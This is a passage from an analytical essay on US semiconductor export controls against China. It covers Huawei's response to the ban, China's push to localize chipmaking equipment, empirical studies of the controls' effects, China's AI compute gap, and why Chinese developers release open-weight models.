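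Washington never lifted the ban, so nobody knows whether Huawei would go back to foreign suppliers if it did. But from late 2020 it licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei phone processors without 5G, which Huawei used in its flagship phones. Huawei returned to its own processor in 2023, while Qualcomm could still sell to it, and Washington revoked the licence in 2024. Huawei's switch is some evidence of entrenchment, but Qualcomm's 4G chips were an inferior substitute, and Huawei had good reason to expect that Washington would eventually revoke the licence.

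### A stronger rival, or years lost

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, argues that the 2019 cut-off seemed to condemn Huawei to irreversible decline but instead started a rapidly progressing effort to do without American technology. The paper predicts that Chinese products nearly as good as Western ones will win sales at home and that the revenue will fund further research. Fortune (2025) likewise described Huawei as thriving after it had "adapted" to sanctions.

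Supporters of the ban can answer that survival is a low standard. In 2020 Huawei was competing with Apple and Samsung for the lead in phones worldwide, with processors from the best factory available. Six years later it leads only in China, and it has had to spend money and engineers' time rebuilding things it used to buy. If the purpose was to keep Huawei from dominating the world's phone market, the ban worked. The ban had much less effect on Huawei's network equipment business, which worried American officials more than its phones did. Huawei described that business as stable in 2021, the company's worst year overall.

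The argument that the ban created a stronger rival is most convincing for the supply chain. If Huawei still bought from TSMC, it would probably have better phones and AI chips today, but SMIC and hundreds of smaller Chinese firms would be without their most capable customer. Other Chinese companies can also buy from those suppliers, so Huawei's accounts will not show all of the ban's effects. In AI chips, Huawei also gained from later American limits on what Nvidia could sell in China, which removed much of its strongest competition.

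## The October 2022 chip controls and China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued controls that applied to every buyer in China, whereas the rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC had applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. The new controls restricted the fastest AI chips and, more importantly, the machines, parts and expert help that a factory needs to make advanced chips. China's government had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2006, so the controls cannot have created its commitment to doing so. But they pushed Chinese chip factories to buy Chinese machines, which years of subsidy had mostly failed to do. So far, China has gained much more in older chips than in the most advanced ones.

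### What the rules forbid

The first Trump administration mostly took what the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* calls an "actor-based approach", adding individual firms such as Huawei to the Entity List. The October 2022 rules instead required a licence for specified technologies, whoever the Chinese buyer was.

For chips, the rules required exporters to get a licence for any processor that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard processors for training AI models, exceeded both limits. A wider foreign-produced direct product rule applied the same limits to chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology.

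The rules covered any Chinese factory that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Exporters needed a licence to supply such a factory with American goods of any kind. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help it make those chips, even if none of its machines were American. The rules also restricted parts for Chinese firms that build chipmaking machines.

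Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on some of their own chipmaking machines during 2023. That November, the United States extended its controls to more chips and equipment, and to other countries under American arms embargoes to make resale harder. In December 2024 it added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Caixin Global's *Why US Chip Curbs on China Could Backfire* (2024) explains that this round mainly targeted chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and widened the foreign-produced direct product rule again. Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, told the stock exchange that its listing would not materially affect its business, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New US Export Curbs* (2024).

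Under the controls, Chinese firms could still legally buy most machines for making older chips (28 nanometres and above), which are used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

### Why the machines matter most

A ban on chips alone gives China a reason to build a substitute, while controls on machines raise the cost of building it.

Chipmaking machines are also a good chokepoint because six companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan lead the industry. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped a sale to SMIC in 2019. Chipmakers also need expertise to use the machines well. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written for CSIS in late 2024, describes how foreign toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan factories, install equipment and solve production problems. Some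 also did contract research on advanced processes. The October 2022 rules ended this help for advanced plants but not for older ones.

The rules also fixed the technical limit on what China could buy. Earlier administrations had used a "sliding scale", which let China buy better machines each year as long as they were some years behind the best. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that this was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the best machine in the world and the best one China may buy grows every year.

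### A small yard or an encirclement

Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning the United States would guard a few technologies strictly and leave other trade alone. In a speech in April 2023, he called the chip rules "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". A month earlier, Xi Jinping had told political delegates that Western countries, led by the United States, were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

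Sales figures support Sullivan's description. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is partly an estimate). The US government would probably not have allowed this if it had wanted to strangle China's whole chip industry.

Other features of the controls gave even skeptical Chinese officials some reason to suspect containment. The United States kept restricting more technologies, and it had announced in advance that it would update the rules every year. A Chinese factory manager who could legally buy a machine in 2023 had no assurance of getting spare parts for it in 2025. The stated aim was also broader than keeping certain chips out of weapons. By Glaser's test, a state that feared only Chinese missiles might well have restricted supercomputer chips, but it would have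 been less likely to stop its citizens from helping a commercial factory make flash storage for phones.

### Plans and money before 2022

Allen's main argument concerns timing. China's science plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology and started "mega projects" to achieve it. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for chips, and in 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme to replace imports and lead in high-technology industries. A technical roadmap published that September set targets for chipmaking equipment:

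- Chinese firms were to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nanometre chips by 2020.
- They were to supply 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometre chips by 2025.
- They were to build their own EUV machines by 2030.

China then funded the plans. The national fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October rules.

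This is strong evidence that the 2022 controls did not start the drive, but it does not rule out that earlier export controls strengthened it. Allen also reports that the American ban on sales to ZTE in April 2018 made "a massive impression" on Chinese political and business leaders. The central government afterwards told local governments to do everything in their power for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the company was acting out of fear of future restrictions. China's ambition was older than any of these measures, but its urgency rose sharply in 2018 and 2019, before the October 2022 rules.

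The national funds show a similar pattern. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second 204 billion in 2019 and the third 344 billion in May 2024. The funds came five years apart, so the timing of the third needs no special explanation, but its size might. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the same growth would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan. The October 2022 rules could account for the remaining 44 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion), or 15% more than this crude baseline. The baseline probably includes some of the effect of earlier controls, since the second fund came after the bans on ZTE and Huawei.

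The wording of the five-year plans has also become stronger. The plan for 2021 to 2025 already treated technological self-reliance as a pillar of national development and named chips as a priority. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and several other fields. Provinces have turned these priorities into targets. In January 2026 Zhejiang set a goal of designing and making chips and equipment at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years. Such goals are easy to announce and are weak evidence of how much governments will spend.

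### The atomic bomb as a model

Chinese officials call their method the "new whole-nation system". The party chooses a technology, puts ministries, laboratories and firms under central direction, and accepts a high cost. The original version was the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970.

China's nuclear weapons programme also lost a foreign supplier. In 1955 Mao Zedong's government decided to build an atomic bomb, and it relied on Soviet help. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over a prototype it had promised, and it recalled its advisers the next year. Chinese scientists named their project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. In 1962 the party put a special committee led by Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of the programme.

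Xi drew on this history during a visit to Hubei province in April 2018, about ten days after the ban on ZTE. He said that China had built the bombs and the satellite under a foreign blockade by concentrating its resources, and that it must now "discard illusions" and rely on itself. A party leadership meeting in 2019 endorsed the new system for core technologies. In September 2022, a month before the American rules came out, a party commission under Xi approved guidelines for the system.

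The history supports the idea that denial creates ability less than Chinese leaders suggest. China had decided to build the bomb four years before the Soviet refusal, and Soviet engineers had helped to design plants and train scientists before they left. Chipmaking is also harder to direct centrally in one respect. A chip factory has to turn out thousands of wafers a month with very few faults, at a price customers will pay, whereas a nuclear programme succeeds if a few devices work, whatever they cost. Japan's synthetic fuel plants and the Soviet Ryad computers fell short at this kind of production.

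### Customers that subsidies had not won

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, who made a similar argument about Huawei, think the controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which central direction had not done. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), they write that an estimated $150 billion in public funding had helped Chinese suppliers make chips and chipmaking machines but had not persuaded Chinese customers to buy the more advanced ones.

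Chinese factory managers preferred to buy from Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron because a faulty etching machine can ruin wafers worth far more than the savings from buying a cheaper domestic one. After the controls, foreign machines also became risky, since their suppliers might lose the right to service them.

Purchases since 2022 fit this account. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of one group of furnaces at SMIC's 28-nanometre plants. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their Chinese sales were still growing, but would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing American equipment out of their factories. However, some of the shift is due to government orders rather than companies' own caution. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

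The paper presents a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 as following the October controls. The controls were in force for less than three months of that year, so they can explain only a small part of the fall.

Allen had already given reasons to doubt that controls speed up localization. China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any American export controls. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which opened with Washington's full acceptance, now buys over 95% of its parts locally and has helped train suppliers for its Chinese competitors. Allen also found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015 but somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation is that the 2022 rules added little to China's commitment to localization, which was already near its limit, while making it harder for Chinese toolmakers to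 get foreign parts and advice. Another is that Chinese factories spent their budgets on foreign machines while they still could.

Allen considers what would have happened without controls by imagining that the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines without restriction. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own submarine industry, because it would not trust the offer to last. The example is extreme, and a commercial chip factory has more reason than a navy to prefer the better product. But the example shows why unrestricted sales would not have ended state support for Chinese toolmakers.

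The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Allen accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want domestic equipment more, and objects only to treating that desire as proof of faster progress. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell can accept that the subsidies came first. They also have data for an additional year, when domestic toolmakers' sales rose most. The most likely explanation is that China would have kept subsidizing its toolmakers in any case, and that the controls brought them customers several years earlier than subsidies alone would have.

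### What the statistical studies measured

Economists have tried to estimate such effects by comparing firms or goods under American controls with similar ones outside them. Only one of these studies, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), tests the October 2022 rules directly. Written for the European Commission's research service, it uses monthly data on exports of 32 chip-related product types from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares the change in exports of a controlled product to China with the changes in exports of the same product to other countries and of uncontrolled products to China. This removes changes that affected the product everywhere, such as a worldwide chip shortage, and changes that affected all Chinese imports.

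They estimate that the controls cut American chip exports to China by 21.6%, though this result is only marginally significant. American equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year (the model's coefficient is 0.508 on a logarithmic scale). A stricter version of the model puts the rise at about 37%. Equipment exports rose by 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan.

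Bonnet and colleagues call this an unintended effect, because China replaced American suppliers with others. The increase probably has several causes. Chinese factories were stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls came into force, and American toolmakers were moving production abroad. Allen found that these toolmakers' sales in China went from 1.1 times American equipment exports to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024, as firms expanded plants in Singapore and Malaysia. Bonnet and colleagues report a 94% rise in Singapore's exports, but some of those machines may therefore have come from American companies. The trade categories are also too broad to separate advanced machines from older ones, so the increase could consist largely of machines that the rules still allowed. Either way, the controls led China to buy more foreign equipment in the short run, which is a sign of commitment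 to making chips but postponed independence from foreign toolmakers.

Most other studies cover firms on the American lists. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, tracks Chinese firms' supplier relationships before and after the United States listed the firms. After listing, these firms formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted firms did. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they were replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. The study counts relationships but does not measure the value or quality of what the new suppliers sold. The 156 affected American suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, about $130 billion in total.

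Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to gain. A conference poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports that shares in the Chinese suppliers of firms newly listed under export restrictions rose 3.48% more than would be expected from overall market movements, while shares in those firms' American suppliers fell 2.93%.

It is less clear whether listed firms do more research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity at listed manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of the firm's size, so it can rise because the firm shrinks. For example, if a firm's assets fall by 14% and its research budget stays the same, its research spending as a share of assets rises by about 16%. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and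 Firm R&D*, suspected that this had misled earlier researchers. They compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that listed firms' assets fell but their research spending did not change significantly. The state's commitment did grow, since firms under the strictest licensing policy received more government support.

Studies of patents disagree too. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, used companies on the Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, matched 182 sanctioned firms with similar ones and found that the sanctioned firms produced fewer and less-cited patents. The decline came entirely from firms that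 had previously worked with American inventors. Cao and colleagues have the better measure of capability because they also covered firms outside the stock market and weighted patents by how often later ones cited them. A count of applications can rise because a firm wants to look innovative to the officials who subsidise it.

The largest effects come from a 2007 rule, under which the United States began to require licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Officials had proposed to cover 77 product types but dropped 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 controlled types with firms that had imported only the 18 others. The first group raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Among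 their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%. The base was probably very low, since the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

This is the best natural experiment of the group, but the 18 product types were not chosen at random. Officials dropped goods that mattered less to the military or that China could get elsewhere. The 2006 science plan may also have been directing money to some of the fields the rule covered. If so, part of the rise would have happened without the rule.

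| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | Controlled and uncontrolled goods, 2017–2024 | American chip exports to China down 21.6%; other economies' equipment exports up 66.2% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | Listed and unlisted Chinese firms | 49–60% more new Chinese suppliers |
| Hu and colleagues | Listed and unlisted manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Research intensity up 16.58% |
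| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched firms, 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
| Zhang and colleagues | Firms on Chinese exchanges, 2017–2022 | More patent applications and research |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 sanctioned firms and matched ones, 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods inside and outside the 2007 rule | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |

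The evidence is more consistent for suppliers than for the sanctioned firms. Even Cao and colleagues, who found harm to these firms, report a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply them with technology. This supports the claim that controls help domestic suppliers by sending them customers.

### Chips and machines from Chinese factories

Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic production to supply 70% of China's chips by 2025. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put the actual figure at about 30%. Most of the growth has been in older chips, where China now has about half of the world's capacity. In advanced chips, the controls have largely held Chinese factories at 7 nanometres, a level TSMC was mass-producing in 2018.

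China's share of world chip production rose sharply during 2023, but Bonnet and colleagues link the increase to new factories that resulted from earlier industrial policy. A plant that opened in 2023 was almost certainly under construction before October 2022, just as development of TaihuLight's processor was well advanced before the Intel ban.

Published figures for chipmaking equipment seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things.

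| Domestic share | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 2023 | Value of equipment bought by all customers operating in China (Allen) |
| 15% | About 2023 | Estimate by the research firm Bernstein, cited by Allen |
| 10–15% | Before the controls | China's equipment market (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell) |
| 25%, then 35% | 2024, then 2025 | China's equipment market (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell) |
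| 40% | 2025 | Etching and thin-film deposition machines only |
| 30% | Target for 2025 | Machines for 20 to 14 nanometre chips only |

Allen's 9.6% includes purchases by foreign companies with factories in China, which have less reason to choose Chinese machines. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell do not say what market their 35% is a share of, so the two figures do not show that the share nearly quadrupled in two years. They also write that 35% exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But that target covered only machines for fairly advanced chips, and they say the recent gains probably came mostly from machines for older chips.

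The share can also rise without any increase in sales of domestic equipment. Suppose Chinese factories buy 10 units of domestic equipment and 40 of foreign equipment, a domestic share of 20%. If they have stockpiled enough foreign machines to buy only 25 the next year, and still buy 10 domestic ones, the share rises to 29%. The heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM predicted in July 2024 that Chinese purchases would soon fall for this reason. Even so, an increase from 25% to 35% in one year is large, and Naura's position at SMIC suggests that much of it is real.

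### The lithography prototype

Lithography is the hardest gap to close. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype EUV machine. A team of former ASML engineers reportedly built it using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. According to Reuters, which broke the story in December 2025, people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

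The prototype is stronger evidence of commitment than of capability. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to a machine that customers could use for mass production. The Shenzhen team may find a second machine harder to build than the first, since the team cannot count on finding more old parts. The goal of a Chinese EUV machine by 2030 also dates from the 2015 roadmap, seven years before the October 2022 rules and four years before the Dutch government stopped the sale to SMIC, so by the timing test the controls did not produce it. But Chinese chipmakers had intended to buy ASML's machines in the meantime, and their interest in a domestic one must have grown when they could not.

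### Computing power at Horinger

The controls were meant above all to limit China's computing power for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). The researchers counted the cooling units on each building in satellite pictures and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. They then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale a few months before each building opened.

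Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised its estimate for that site to the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which lowers Horinger's capacity to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's. Much of Colossus 2's lead comes from better chips, since one of Nvidia's newer processors is about as powerful as three 910Cs.

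A single site cannot show the whole national gap, and at least two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also suggests a large gap, estimating that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips, a shortage the controls on chipmaking machines were meant to cause. Horinger may also overstate what Chinese factories can produce, because some of its 910C processors could contain silicon from TSMC.

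Huawei is still expanding its Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will open in late December 2026 and one more in early 2028, with Ascend 950 chips. The site would then have the computing power of about 141,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

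## Chinese open-weight AI models after the chip controls

Chinese AI developers have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, but they publish most of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and sell access to them. The chip shortage clearly affected how Chinese developers use compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. The evidence that it made them publish their models is much weaker, and in November 2026 Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed.

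### Copies, papers and patents

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, make the most detailed attempt to connect this openness with American controls. They reason that developers who might lose access to foreign chips or closed models will place more value on a model they can run themselves and nobody can withdraw. American restrictions should then increase the use of open models in China.

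Chinese policy documents link openness to the aims of drawing in more developers and firms, setting common technical standards, and depending less on foreign technology. Chinese open models multiplied after 2022, and Alibaba released more than 100 in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

Jin and colleagues' main test uses GitHub, a site where programmers share code projects. Developers who want to use or change a project can "fork" it, or copy it into their own account. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks in the five weeks on either side of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and a further revision in December 2024. They compared each week with the week before the event.

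Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week for developers associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The Chinese increase equals one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks. The gap between the two countries was widest around the export controls. A further comparison subtracts the change in other kinds of repositories, in case Chinese developers had become more active overall.

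The paper also counts preprints on ways of saving compute, such as shrinking models or running them on phones. After October 2022, Chinese output of these preprints grew relative to American output. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a change of emphasis, but they compare numbers of papers, not the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency. China's total output of AI papers grew sharply in these years, so its efficiency papers could have increased without any change of emphasis. For example, if Chinese researchers doubled their output from 1,000 papers to 2,000 and kept 10% of it on efficiency, their efficiency papers would rise from 100 to 200.

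Finally, the paper examines where Chinese models are used. Researchers in China and the United States mention them at similar rates, but US patents almost never name Qwen or DeepSeek, although they often name Llama and ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than they disclose. Publication delays may also help explain this, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing. Most applications that drew on DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would have appeared only from mid-2026.

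### Why the forks show only an association

Jin and colleagues are right to say only that containment is "associated with" the rise of open AI in China, because new AI models came out within weeks of the US measures. DeepSeek released its V3 model within five weeks of the December 2024 controls. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out thirteen days after the CHIPS Act, and the study's list of language-model repositories consists of generative AI projects. Developers rush to copy a popular new release regardless of US policy. The comparison with American developers removes this effect only if the release was equally popular in both countries.

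The study also infers a developer's country from the time of day, assigning forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If these hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses in its public records, the Chinese series covers three-quarters of the day, including the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. In that case, some of the forks counted as Chinese must have come from Europe, India or the United States, though the longer window alone would not produce a twelvefold difference.

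The Chinese government also began promoting open source well before the chip controls. The "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan adopted in 2021 supported open-source communities. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source and openness" in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces that phrase to China's 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. By the timing test, the official commitment to openness came before the controls, though later documents made it more explicit.

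Even a perfect study of forks would not explain why a Chinese company would publish a model that cost it millions of dollars to train. Forks measure how much developers use open software, and Chinese developers copied American open models extensively too.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of a model engineered under the controls. It was trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the October 2022 limits. The H800 kept most of the H100's computing speed but had slower links to other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that link speed fell from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Washington restricted the H800 as well in October 2023.

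DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Large models need constant traffic between chips, so slow links can leave processors idle. The table shows the main techniques that saved compute or reduced idle time, as Zhao and colleagues and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describe them. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Technique | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixture of experts** | Divides the model into many parts and uses only a few for each token | 37 billion of 671 billion parameters active at a time |
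| **Latent attention** | Compresses the model's working record of the text so far | 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 |
| **8-bit training** | Does most calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | Up to twice the speed in theory |
| **DualPipe** | Moves data between chips while they calculate | Hides transfers that would take about as long as the calculations |
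| **Limited routing** | Sends each token to at most four machines | At most four transfers between machines instead of eight |

DeepSeek's V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, roughly a tenth of what the largest Llama 3.1 needs. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and many people quote it as the cost of R1 although it is the cost of V3.

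DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 further training in reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the first version learned only from automatic rewards, mainly for answers that a program could check. The usual method also trains a second model to predict how good each answer will be, which takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek instead had the model answer each question several times and scored each answer against the group:

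score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the right ones more likely without a second model.

The controls explain some of these choices better than others. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation across several chips, because the H800's links were too slow for it. They also say their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over 2,000. But mixture of experts, latent attention and 8-bit training save money on any chip. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a combative essay on AI economics, argues that American labs knew the same techniques but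 had less reason to economise because the cloud companies that sold them compute were also their investors. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to economise, because its cheaper models had already set off a price war among Chinese developers.

Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have used many of the same techniques on a larger cluster. The techniques also do little to offset the American lead in computing power, because DeepSeek published them and an American lab with ten times the chips can use them too.

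### The business case for giving models away

A company with the second-best model has trouble charging a high price for it, but can win users and attention from the leader by giving it away. Meta did this with LLaMA in February 2023, and the French start-up Mistral has also released open models. Neither company faced chip controls, so a company can choose to release open models without a shortage of chips.

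Chinese companies have other reasons to publish their models. Webster says that doing so can help them attract investment, recruit staff and win foreign customers for Chinese cloud services, and that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups what an open release could do. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, told AI Proem that open work also lets researchers take credit for their work and change jobs more easily. Some may also publish out of conviction. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has embraced the open-source culture that American technologists used to promote, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

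The strongest commercial motive for releasing open weights may be to win users abroad. Chinese businesses spend little on software, and ChinaTalk's *Why it Sucks to Work in AI in China* describes open source as one of the few real ways to reach foreign users. A Brazilian bank might refuse to send its data to a server in Hangzhou but agree to run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that open weights protect a country against losing access to closed American models, a risk that became more concrete in 2026.

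Chip controls can strengthen these motives. Webster notes that Chinese labs do not have enough chips to serve many users while also training their next models. Publishing a model's weights lets users run it on their own hardware. The controls also help to keep Chinese companies behind, which makes giving models away attractive. The business and containment explanations therefore overlap. Most likely, Chinese companies would have released many open models anyway, as Meta and Mistral did, and the shortage led them to release more of their best ones.

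### Chinese open models in late 2026

Chinese models now lead the open-weight market in downloads. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that they accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year, the largest share of any country. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Both reports come from Chinese state media but cite Hugging Face's data. Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems can fetch the same file many times.

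OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures use more directly. In one week of August 2026 it handled 34.25 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures overstate China's position in the whole market. Price explains much of the demand. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* describes companies that send simple tasks to cheap models, often Chinese ones, and save the expensive American models for hard problems.

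The best open models are still behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and another of its estimates is three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then widened again.

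### How easily openness could end

Alibaba has shown that a company can reverse course quickly. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its top "Max" series, according to a Korean developers' forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). It still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. One company's decision does not show that the whole industry is turning away from openness. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, released its flagship Kimi K3 as an open-weight model as recently as July 2026, Guangming Online reported.

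The Chinese government could order companies to close their models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials and companies met to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed requiring only a simple filing for basic open-source tools, but keeping the most sensitive models in China or unpublished. Officials had not decided whether to impose any limits. Webster interprets Xi's July speech as also leaving the question open, because Xi praised openness and then called for security and control.

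Developers have built more than 300,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and those who want open weights could move to a competitor if Alibaba stopped publishing them. But a company can keep most of these developers by publishing its smaller models, as Alibaba intends to. Nor would it have to abandon a large investment it had already paid for, as it would if it closed a chip factory. It can decide whether to publish each new model, although it cannot recall weights it has already released.

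Openness therefore does not look entrenched. Alibaba closed its flagship model while advanced chips were still scarce in China, and that scarcity had supposedly caused its commitment to openness. The habit of saving compute seems more durable. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters for each token, down from 95 billion in its predecessor, and in Alibaba's own test the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Chinese engineers would have little reason to give up these savings if chips became plentiful, because a cheaper model would still let them serve more customers with the same machines.

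## Nvidia's H20 and H200: controls eased, purchases discouraged

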